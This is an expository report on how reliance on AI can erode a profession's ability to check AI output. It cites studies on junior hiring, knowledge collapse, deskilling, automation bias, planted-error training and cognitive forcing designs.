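A profession can become dependent on AI without anyone choosing it. In Smith Business Insight's *When AI Agents Are Too Smart for Our Own Good* (2026), the economist Christopher Cotton describes a capable junior worker whose employer rewards output, such as the number of briefs a lawyer writes. She might prefer to understand her material deeply, but if she works without AI, she may fall behind less capable colleagues who use it. Cotton compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice for themselves leaves the group worse off.

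Employers used to give juniors routine memos and basic analyses because someone had to do them, and the juniors learned to judge such work along the way. If AI does the routine work, an employer has to pay for that learning separately and may lose the junior to a competitor once she is good. Cotton expects some future doctors to be very good at using AI to diagnose common problems but unable to handle rare ones.

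People who still work without AI also give their colleagues something to compare its output with. If half a department estimates costs by hand and the other half uses AI, a consistent error in the AI's estimates will show up as a difference between the two sets. Once everyone uses the AI, that difference disappears and the error looks like normal practice.

### How a profession runs short of checkers

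Suppose that a profession has 100 people who can check the AI's work. Each year 5% of them leave and 20 juniors enter, of whom a share *s* become capable checkers. If there are *N* checkers this year, next year there will be

0.95*N* + 20*s*.

If a quarter of the juniors become checkers, five people replace the five who leave, and the number stays at 100. If only a tenth do, the number falls towards 40, the level at which the two new checkers a year balance the 5% who leave. The table adds some variations:

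| What changes | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 juniors enter instead of 20 | 92 | 87 | 80 |
| A tenth of juniors become checkers | 76 | 62 | 40 |
| Both of these | 73 | 56 | 32 |
| A tenth become checkers, and another 3% of checkers a year lose the skill | 58 | 39 | 25 |

The decline is easy to miss at first. In the third row, the profession has 97 checkers after a year, which could be ordinary variation. The decline is also slow to reverse. If, after ten years, a quarter of juniors start becoming checkers again, the number rises only from 76 to about 86 over the next ten years.

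Meanwhile, there may be more to check. If the AI's output grows by 10% a year, each of the 76 remaining checkers would have about 3.4 times as much to check as each checker had at the start.

These figures are invented, and the fall from a quarter to a tenth is a guess. The experiments in the previous section suggest that some people learn less when AI does their practice for them, but other participants learned as much or more, depending on the kind of help the AI gave. The number of juniors who enter is easier to measure.

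### Are fewer juniors getting in?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

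Employment of young workers fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to support their own work. In a summary of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on *codified* knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on *tacit* knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. If AI caused these changes, employers are cutting the jobs in which people used to turn codified knowledge into tacit knowledge.

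It is disputed whether AI caused the decline in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI, blame interest rates. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, as US interest rates began to rise and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023, and few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot so quickly.

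A general hiring freeze would look like a problem specific to young workers. If a profession has equal numbers of people at every age and hires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because people move up from the younger ones.

Interest rates explain the later data less well. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and kept growing long after rates had peaked. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that early-career employment in the most exposed industries fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It attributes at most a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy. So AI is a better explanation for the recent widening than for the first drop.

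Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) lists low hiring across the economy as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. That finding and the gap could both be true if graduates who cannot get a job in an exposed occupation take one elsewhere. They would have work but would not be learning to check AI in the occupation they had hoped to enter.

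The cause of the fall in hiring matters to the supply of checkers mainly because it affects whether hiring will recover. A junior who isn't hired because of interest rates learns no more than one whose work went to an AI system. In the table, hiring a fifth fewer juniors reduces the number of checkers by eight in ten years, while a fall in the share of juniors who learn reduces it by 24. The payroll data cover only the fall in hiring, which is the smaller problem.

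Surveys give some idea of how clinicians see the risk to their profession. In a June 2026 survey reported by Lenharo, 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports another survey, in which 70% of doctors were "very" or "somewhat" concerned about the skills of those now in training. According to ThePrint, daily use of AI among doctors rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, so most of the worried doctors can't have had long to observe any loss. The AAMC, which represents US medical colleges, notes that there is still little evidence of widespread deskilling.

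### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

A profession could lose most of its checkers and still have its textbooks, journals and forums. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of whether that shared knowledge would survive. It works as follows:

1. A good decision needs *general knowledge*, such as how a disease works, and *context-specific knowledge*, such as what is wrong with this patient. Context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge.
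2. A doctor who works hard on a case learns about the patient. She also learns a little about medicine, which reaches other doctors.
3. Her own reward comes from getting this patient right. What she adds to general knowledge is too small to benefit her, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work.
4. Agentic AI, which in this model means AI that gives advice tailored to the case, tells her much of what she would have found out about the patient. She therefore works less.
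5. General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. If doctors work less, they replace less of it.
6. With less general knowledge, knowing about a particular patient is worth less, so the next generation of doctors has even less reason to make an effort.

Suppose that hard work raises a doctor's chance of reading a case correctly from 60% to 80%. If the AI's advice already takes her to 90%, the same work might add only three points. In the model, the reward for a little more effort is proportional to

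*G*(*X*) × *g*(*Y*).

Here *X* is the stock of general knowledge, and *G*(*X*) is the chance that that knowledge is good enough for the decision. *Y* is how precisely the doctor knows the case, including from the AI's advice, and *g*(*Y*) is how much a little more precision would help. Better advice raises *Y*, which lowers *g*(*Y*).

General knowledge then changes from one generation to the next:

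next *X* = 1/(Σ² + 1/(*X* + *c*)),

where *c* is what everyone's effort adds and Σ² is how much the world changes in the meantime. If Σ² is 0.1 and *c* is 5, *X* stays at 5. If AI leads people to cut their effort so that *c* falls to 2, *X* declines and settles at about 3.6, provided that effort falls no further. But step 6 says that it will fall further, and the outcome depends on how much.

The risk depends crucially on the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which people work about a third less when the reward falls by 10%.

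The number comes from what happens when general knowledge has almost disappeared. If the remaining knowledge halves, maintaining it takes only a quarter of the effort. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge continues to shrink.

Below the threshold, more accurate AI leaves a profession with less general knowledge, but there is no tipping point. Above the threshold, a profession can sustain its general knowledge if it starts with enough, but loses all of it if it starts with too little. Acemoglu and colleagues call this total loss *knowledge collapse*. The starting amount needed to avoid it rises as the AI becomes more accurate, until no amount is enough.

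In both cases, people are better off with moderately accurate AI than with extremely accurate AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider adding noise to the AI's advice, if necessary after withholding it for a period, so that people go back to learning for themselves. In the model, more effective pooling of what people learn always helps. But the accuracy a profession can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge.

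### Which assumptions produce the collapse

The result depends heavily on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. Some advice, such as a navigation app's directions in an unfamiliar city, works even for people who understand nothing about the subject. If most AI advice is like that, losing general knowledge would matter much less to the people who follow it.

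The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in two extensions. In the first, AI also helps people pool what they know, and general knowledge still erodes as long as the pooling doesn't improve too quickly. In the second, AI produces some new knowledge by itself, and the stock of general knowledge can fall to a low level but not to zero. They consider the basic assumption reasonable where checking AI's results is slow or costly, and much less so where a machine can check them, as with the mathematical proof described earlier. The model therefore fits best in the fields where people most need to be able to judge AI.

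Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the model depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. Professional norms, curiosity or compulsory training might keep people learning even when AI makes it less rewarding. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention the minimum years of training for doctors. People might also add to shared knowledge by putting the effort they save into harder problems. Kallel and El Louadi write that the central mechanism would fail if this happened systematically.

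Another objection is that the model treats everyone as identical and has each generation work for one period before a new one replaces it. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that overlapping generations would change the results about stability, because older people pass on what they know. But in a workplace, older people usually pass on knowledge while working with juniors, so this protection weakens if employers stop hiring juniors or have them work mainly with AI.

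The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. The answers people get from a chatbot help nobody else. But some of the discussion may have moved to company wikis and private chats, where researchers cannot count it. There are signs of the first steps towards erosion in one field, but no evidence that any profession is near a tipping point.

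### What happens when the AI goes away

Outages give a glimpse of how much people depend on AI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's Claude failed for thousands of users, and monitoring sites logged more than 4,700 reports at the peak. NDTV quotes a start-up founder who realised that he had not typed a line of code in two months. He also joked that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%, but nobody measured the actual loss.

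Serious disruptions to AI apps have become more common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that four major AI apps had six days of serious disruption between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. But when Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all had problems at once, the University of Iowa's IT department said in a notice that it had not yet observed any direct impact on campus users.

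Planned withdrawal from AI shows more of what people do without it. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study was over or dropped them. Others accepted lower-quality work, such as an email to a professor in imperfect English. Participants often underestimated how long work would take, and one worked overtime or rearranged her schedule.

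Some also found they could not do part of their job. A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", because he had got used to pasting code back and forth without understanding it. A student said she would not have joined the study in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not much want to learn.

Participants had also come to feel that they burdened other people by asking for help. When the study forced them to ask, two found human help more useful than a language model's. A personal habit of not asking can affect a whole workplace, because people who never ask each other questions miss chances to teach and to find out who knows what.

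The researchers chose these ten people because they were dependent on AI, and most were students in their twenties. Four days without AI is also too short to tell whether people have lost a skill or are only inconvenienced by losing a tool. Several participants said they understood their work better without AI.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. Experienced developers produced about as much as before, with minor slowdowns on simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better code without ChatGPT. But the ban came about four months after ChatGPT's release, when its code was much less reliable than it is now and few people had had time to lose skills. The study is therefore weak evidence about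 developers who have written no code themselves for two months, let alone those who have never worked without AI.

An outage shows whether people can do the work without AI, but it is a crude test of dependence because everyone knows that the AI has stopped. If an update makes the AI worse at one kind of case, a workforce that can't judge its output may carry on as usual.

### When dependence does no harm

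Most people are slower at long division than their grandparents were, and it hardly matters. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) make a similar point about programmers in *Autonomy by Design*. Losing some ability to write code alone may not be a problem if programmers can do more with AI than they could before. They are more worried about people losing the ability to make decisions.

People can safely depend on a tool if they know how reliable it is, can see when it fails, and have specialists who check it for them. A calculator is very reliable, since it gives the same correct answer every time. Errors are harder to see, because someone who types 540 instead of 450 gets a plausible answer, but this is the user's mistake, and redoing the sum will usually reveal it. Engineers can test the device for everyone, because arithmetic is the same in every office.

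More complicated machines can also meet the conditions. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of MRI scanners, whose operators learn to recognise the ways a scan can go wrong. If a patient stops holding their breath too early, the operators see it and pause the scan. Pilots likewise learn what to do when a warning light comes on. In the Boeing 737 Max accidents, pilots did not know what was failing or how to correct it, and this was later recognised as a serious design error.

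AI tools do worse on *known reliability*, because their reliability varies with the mix of cases and can change with an update. Reliability is easier to establish for a narrow tool that an organisation tests on its own cases and retests with every update.

Whether a failure is visible depends on the task as much as on the tool, since a crash is obvious and a security hole is not. Most AI systems have nothing like a warning light, and Buijsman and colleagues note that a system can be badly wrong while reporting high confidence.

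*Checking by specialists* could make up for some of this, and it may not take many people. By the earlier rule, 300 correct outputs in a row show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The number of checks needed is the same whether a profession produces ten thousand outputs a year or ten million. Suppose the work divides into 20 kinds of case, each kind needs 300 checks, and each check takes an hour. Testing a new version then takes 6,000 hours, or about four weeks for each of the 40 checkers who remain in the long run in the illustration above. So even a much smaller group could tell a whole profession how far to trust its tools, if employers gave them the time and the specialists noticed every error.

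Workers who rely on an AI could not check every output. If a 1% error rate is acceptable, as it may be for sorting invoices, the profession can depend on the AI much as it depends on calculators. But if a single error could kill a patient, someone still has to catch errors in each individual case.

The specialists also need a way to learn their skills. The people who can tell whether an AI system has misread a contract are mostly lawyers who once read contracts as juniors, so if AI takes over that junior work, fewer people may learn to check it. Calculators don't create this problem, because the engineers who test them did not learn their trade by doing sums in an accounts office.

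## How can an organisation train people to judge AI and not only to use it?

If junior work no longer produces people who can check AI, an organisation has to train them on purpose. The usual AI course instead teaches staff to use a tool. They learn what it can do, how to write a good request (a *prompt*) and what data to keep out of it. By the end, they can get the tool to produce a decent summary of a report, for example.

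A course in evaluative skill would end with another exercise, in which participants would look at 20 reports and predict which ones the AI would summarise badly. Then they would read its summaries and mark the wrong ones. The trainer would count both the errors they caught and the good summaries they rejected, because someone could catch every error by rejecting every summary.

### What current courses teach

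The US Department of Labor issued an AI literacy framework for employers and training providers in February 2026, as Maurer (2026) reports in *DOL Releases AI Literacy Framework for the U.S. Workforce*. One of its five content areas is evaluating outputs, which includes checking facts against trusted sources and spotting missing steps or faulty logic. For hands-on practice, the framework suggests trying badly written prompts and comparing AI work with human work. None of these exercises has people search for known errors and then find out how many they missed, so a worker could complete them all without learning whether they can evaluate AI output.

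The EU's AI Act also requires organisations that provide or use AI to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, according to *AI literacy*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the latest amendments to the Act to 27 July. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that employers do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

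Teaching people to use AI does not automatically make them better at judging it. In the data-science course described earlier, Ma and colleagues compared students' work before and after an instructor demonstrated the assistant. Afterwards, students took more of their opportunities to write a good prompt, by about 30% on average. But they still took fewer than half of their opportunities to have the AI criticise their work or explain code and errors. They also had much more time for the later assignments, which may explain some of the improvement in their prompts.

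Training people to write better prompts can improve the advice they get from AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The assistant tended to repeat mistakes from the person's first ranking, which made both its advice and the final ranking worse. After people were trained in prompting, the assistant repeated fewer of their mistakes, but it still repeated some.

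Longer courses do not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

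For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If all the harm came from the three flawed cases, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but the errors clearly still lowered the scores of doctors who had taken it substantially.

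Medical students in another study seem to have noticed that AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* compares the diagnostic accuracy of 185 students before and after they used AI. Using AI made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed.

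### Does understanding AI lead to calibrated trust?

Some educators want to teach more than prompting. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue that opaque teaching tools leave pupils with a superficial understanding of AI and no basis for deciding when to trust it. They propose that pupils build simple systems themselves. For example, pupils sort cards of animals by their features, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree, and then program them. They start with a finished version, modify it, and then create their own.

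The hope is that someone who has built such a system will see its errors as results of its data and design, rather than ignoring them or giving up on the system. Haritz and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which lessons on machine learning led laypeople to rely on a model when it did well and to rely on it less when its outputs were doubtful.

They also claim that people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, while novices tend to reject AI and very experienced users may rely on it too much. If this were right, employers would need to avoid making their staff too familiar with AI. But the source they cite does not support the claim. In *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities*, Alruwaili, Alasmari and colleagues (2025) surveyed 400 adults about their familiarity with AI and their confidence in it, and found that confidence rose with familiarity.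 They did not compare this confidence with the accuracy of any system, so they could not tell whose trust was calibrated.

Haritz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their teaching method improves calibration, and that their evidence on teaching practice comes only from schools. A decision tree that a pupil can act out with cards is also much simpler than a language model, whose workings nobody can follow. Building a small classifier may help people understand why AI makes mistakes, but they need to see examples of their employer's system misreading contracts to learn which ones it misreads.

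### Practising on the organisation's own failures

An organisation that already uses AI has a supply of such examples. It could turn them into a course as follows:

1. *Save the failures.* Whenever someone corrects an AI output, they save the request, the output, the right answer and the version of the AI.
2. *Add correct outputs.* A set that contains only errors would teach people to reject everything.
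3. *Have people commit themselves.* They predict whether the AI will get a case right, then see its output and decide whether to accept it.
4. *Give the answer at once.* If several failures have something in common, the trainer describes the pattern and shows similar cases that the AI gets right.
5. *Repeat after each update.* The organisation runs the saved requests on the new version and replaces the lessons that no longer apply.

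The saved failures will be a biased sample because they include only those that somebody noticed. If staff catch wrong totals but overlook missing clauses, the collection will contain mostly wrong totals and train people to find errors they already catch. To correct this, specialists need to check a random sample of the outputs that staff have accepted, which takes a lot of time when errors are rare. If 1% of these outputs contain an error and each takes ten minutes to check, a specialist will need about 83 hours to check 500 outputs and find around five errors. Collecting customer complaints and corrections by other departments takes less time, though these also miss some kinds of error.

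An organisation can't simply borrow another's collection if the two use different models. On the school mathematics problems described earlier, Stringham and colleagues found one failure pattern worth teaching for GPT-4o, but four, seven and seven for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

After an update, the organisation should rerun the cases that the old version got wrong, to see which errors the developer has fixed, and also cases that it got right, to find new errors. If the new version gets 300 of the previously correct cases right and none wrong, then by the rule used earlier for clean records, the rate of new errors on such cases is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A computer can compare the answers if they are numbers or categories. If someone has to read each answer for five minutes, the check takes 25 hours.

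The lessons themselves take little time by comparison. Participants in Stringham and colleagues' experiment took at most 75 minutes, including two rounds of tests. That experiment and the earlier one on exam questions showed that people can learn to predict some of a language model's failures, but that this does not always improve their decisions. Both experiments used public test questions and an old model, and neither followed workers through a model update using cases from their own jobs.

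Some workers will recognise the kind of case the AI tends to get wrong but be unable to handle it themselves. Stringham and colleagues describe this as an open problem. An employer can at least name a colleague to take such cases.

### Why people miss rare errors

Another weakness of training on a set of failures is that half of the outputs may be wrong in the classroom but only one in a hundred at work. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* and have found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as in students. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed to remove it, such as making people wait before they answer or showing them which parts of a picture they have not looked at.

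Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. Fifty students searched pictures for a letter T among Ls, and one picture in ten contained a T. In one block of trials, the researchers added 50 pictures with a T to the usual 250. After each added picture, they circled the T in red and told the student it had been there. Students then found more Ts in the ordinary pictures too, although they received no feedback on those. They hardly ever reported a T that was not there.

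The benefit was mostly limited to targets that appeared often. In another experiment, 81 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers planted one of the letters four times as often as the other. Students' detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the more frequent letter, but only from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, which was not a statistically significant increase. When the researchers never planted one of the letters, students became no better at finding it. Recordings of eye movements suggest that this happened because people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had come to expect.

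Planting wrong figures in AI-written reports might teach reviewers to look for wrong figures without helping them notice missing warnings. An organisation would have to plant several kinds of error and keep adding new ones. Even then, the training would not help reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody had thought of.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used this method for years. A *threat image projection* system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately displays a message that the threat was not real. It also records how many of these images each screener finds. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work.

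Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied the system at one European airport, where screeners found 88% of the planted threats. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, they asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it was in a place where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. If screeners can spot planted threats by these signs, a high score is weaker evidence that they would find a real bomb.

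Becker and colleagues report that airports with the system had higher detection rates than those without it, and that screeners found the work more engaging. However, the performance data are secret, so outside researchers cannot easily determine which settings work best.

Errors planted in AI-written text could be similarly easy to spot. If a manager changes one figure by hand, reviewers may notice that it no longer fits the sentence around it. Real errors from the organisation's collection are better, because the AI made them and at least one person probably missed them.

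### What planted errors would add to a reviewer's week

Suppose a reviewer checks 50 AI outputs a week and 1% are wrong. She sees an average of one error every two weeks, or 25 in a 50-week working year. If she catches 60% of them, she learns from 15 and never finds out about the other 10. Now suppose her employer plants errors in another 4% of the outputs she reviews. This adds two errors a week, or 100 a year, and she learns about all of them because her employer tells her which ones she missed.

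The planted errors also show what share of errors she notices. This is the quantity *d* from the earlier calculation about clean records, which users cannot work out from their own experience. The table assumes that the true share is 60% and gives the margin of error with 95% confidence:

| Period | Real errors she meets | Planted errors she meets | Margin for one reviewer | Margin for a team of ten |
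|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2 | 8 | ±34 points | ±11 points |
| 13 weeks | 6 or 7 | 26 | ±19 points | ±6 points |
| 50 weeks | 25 | 100 | ±10 points | ±3 points |

After a month, the employer knows roughly how well the team catches errors but almost nothing about any one member. An airport-style minimum score for each person would be unfair at this stage, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the long run could easily catch fewer than 40% in a single month.

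The result also helps to estimate how many real errors get through. If the reviewer catches 60 of the 100 planted errors and reports 15 real ones, there were probably about 25 real errors (15/0.6), of which the reviewer missed about 10. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

At ten minutes an item, checking the planted errors takes about 17 hours of her year. If they raise her catch rate from 60% to 70%, slightly more than the gain for the frequently planted letter, she catches two or three more real errors. That is nearly seven hours for each extra error caught, not counting the time to prepare the material. The time is well spent if the error is a wrong drug dose, but not if it is a misfiled invoice. She may also become too suspicious. If she wrongly rejects one more of every hundred correct outputs, she makes about 25 more unnecessary rejections a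 year.

It is also uncertain whether 4% is enough. Becker and colleagues planted a target in one of every six pictures, which raised the share of pictures with a target from 10% to 25%. In the example, the share of wrong outputs rises only from 1% to about 5%.

Planted errors can do damage if people miss them. The guns projected in airport screening exist only on the screen, but an error planted in a contract could reach a client. The safest way is to plant errors in copies of finished cases, or to have software stop the document before it leaves the office. If the test involves an AI agent, the planted command must have no effect even if the user approves it. Employers should also tell staff in advance that they plant errors, just as screeners know about the projected threats. Otherwise, staff may feel that their employer is trying to trick them.

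Planting errors to train people is a method borrowed from airports and laboratories, and the evidence that it works for AI is promising but thin. Researchers have planted errors in the work of current AI agents, but mostly to measure how many of those errors people catch. Anthropic, for example, inserted dangerous commands into its testers' sessions. The closest to a test of training is the study described earlier, in which programmers fixed more hidden errors after seeing their results, but it had no comparison group.

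### Flying by hand

Some abilities may fade unless people regularly work without the machine. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, cites the decay of manual skills as one consequence of supervising automation rather than operating the system directly. Airlines have had to deal with this for decades, because pilots fly by hand for only a small part of most flights.

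*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Stephen Casner and colleagues, examined which flying skills fade. The researchers had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with different amounts of automation, and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

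Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Active supervision may therefore preserve some of the skill without any manual flying, though a correlation among 16 pilots cannot show this.

Regulators have mostly responded by encouraging practice. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert recommending that airlines promote manual flying when conditions are suitable, such as when workload is low. It warned that continuous use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly from a dangerous state. The European regulator gave similar advice the same year.

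Casner's results suggest that the kind of practice matters. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but still follows the map and the computed route mainly practises the skills that had lasted well. To practise the skills that had faded, the pilot would also have to work out where the plane is and what to do next, which is safer in a simulator.

### What carries over to medicine and software

In software, writing routine code might correspond to controlling the aircraft, and understanding how the parts of a program fit together might correspond to knowing its position. If so, programmers would gain more from an hour spent finding the cause of a fault without AI than from an hour writing simple functions. The experiment with a new programming library also suggests this, since people who had used AI trailed the others most on questions about finding errors.

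Doctors could likewise work out a diagnosis and choose the next test before they see any suggestions. The comparison with pilots is less helpful for colonoscopy, where the skill at risk is largely visual. The pilots had kept their ability to scan instruments, but instruments are in fixed places, unlike growths in a colon. The two studies of doctors before and after AI reached different conclusions about whether detection suffers, and neither tested regular practice without AI as a remedy.

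If AI halves the time a case takes, doing one case in ten without it for practice raises total working time by 10%. This practice may also cause errors. In the opening section's example, a worker who takes over one case in ten at random makes about 12 more errors per 1,000 cases than one who always accepts the AI's output. An organisation can avoid these errors by using closed cases, or by comparing the worker's answer with the AI's before anyone acts on either. How often people need to practise is unknown for most office work.

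### Does doing the work teach people to judge AI?

Practice without AI should protect a person's ability to find the right answer alone (*h* in the earlier formula for the catch rate). It is less clear that this practice helps them stick to that answer when the AI suggests a different one (*k*).

An experiment with 27 radiologists, which Sánchez describes, shows how far experience goes. Dratsch and colleagues asked them to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up confidence in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong:

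| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With good suggestions, the three groups did about equally well, so their employers might not have noticed any difference. With bad ones, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. They may have done better because they knew more of the answers or because they were more willing to trust their own judgement. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it did not test the radiologists without suggestions.

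Pilots' experience does not fully protect them either. Gawron describes an experiment in which people could hand a simple sorting task to an automated system that sometimes failed. A third of the pilots kept using it throughout the period when it was failing. The task had little to do with flying, so their flying skill could not have helped them much. But if skilled work taught a general habit of noticing when automation fails, more of them should have switched it off.

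People who practise without AI get better at the work but learn nothing about the AI unless they also see what it would have done. The organisation's collection of failures could supply cases for this. A lawyer might review a closed contract alone, then judge the AI's old review of the same contract, and then see which of them was right. This adds a few minutes to each case, but it shows the employer whether she missed an error because she could not find it herself or because the AI's review led her to abandon a correct answer.

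## How can work, purchasing and measurement support good judgement of AI?

A reviewer who has learned to find an AI system's errors can still miss most of them if her employer gives her too little time. Suppose she receives 50 AI-written contract reviews a week, needs ten minutes to check each one, and catches 60% of the errors in those she checks. Checking all 50 takes more than eight hours. In four hours she can check only 24, and she catches about 29% of the errors across all 50.

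She may also lack authority or information. She might see that an agent is changing the wrong files but have no authority to stop it. Or the supplier may have replaced the model without telling anyone, so she still looks for the old model's errors.

In a study reported in Communications of the ACM, people said they relied on AI more when they were short of time or knew little about the subject. That evidence is self-reported, and a 30-second limit made no reliable difference in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. But people working on a timed puzzle can still think about every answer, while a contract reviewer with half the time she needs never looks at some of the contracts.

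Passi and Singh borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure that other people's decisions made likely. An employee is in this position if they must approve an agent's work but have no time to inspect it and no power to refuse it.

### Answering before the AI does

The order of work is one of the easiest things to change. Most tools show the AI's answer first, and then the person decides whether to accept it. A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts this quick decision to make the person think. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

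Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 online workers. Each worker saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to use instead, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

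Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs. They had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two:

| Help | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong | Meals the AI got right |
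|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 67% |

The forcing designs helped people reject wrong AI suggestions. People using them followed 48% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 64% when the suggestion appeared immediately. But on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people using the forcing designs also did slightly worse when the AI was right.

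The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over waiting. An employer might still prefer that people answer first, because this leaves a record of what they thought before seeing the AI's answer.

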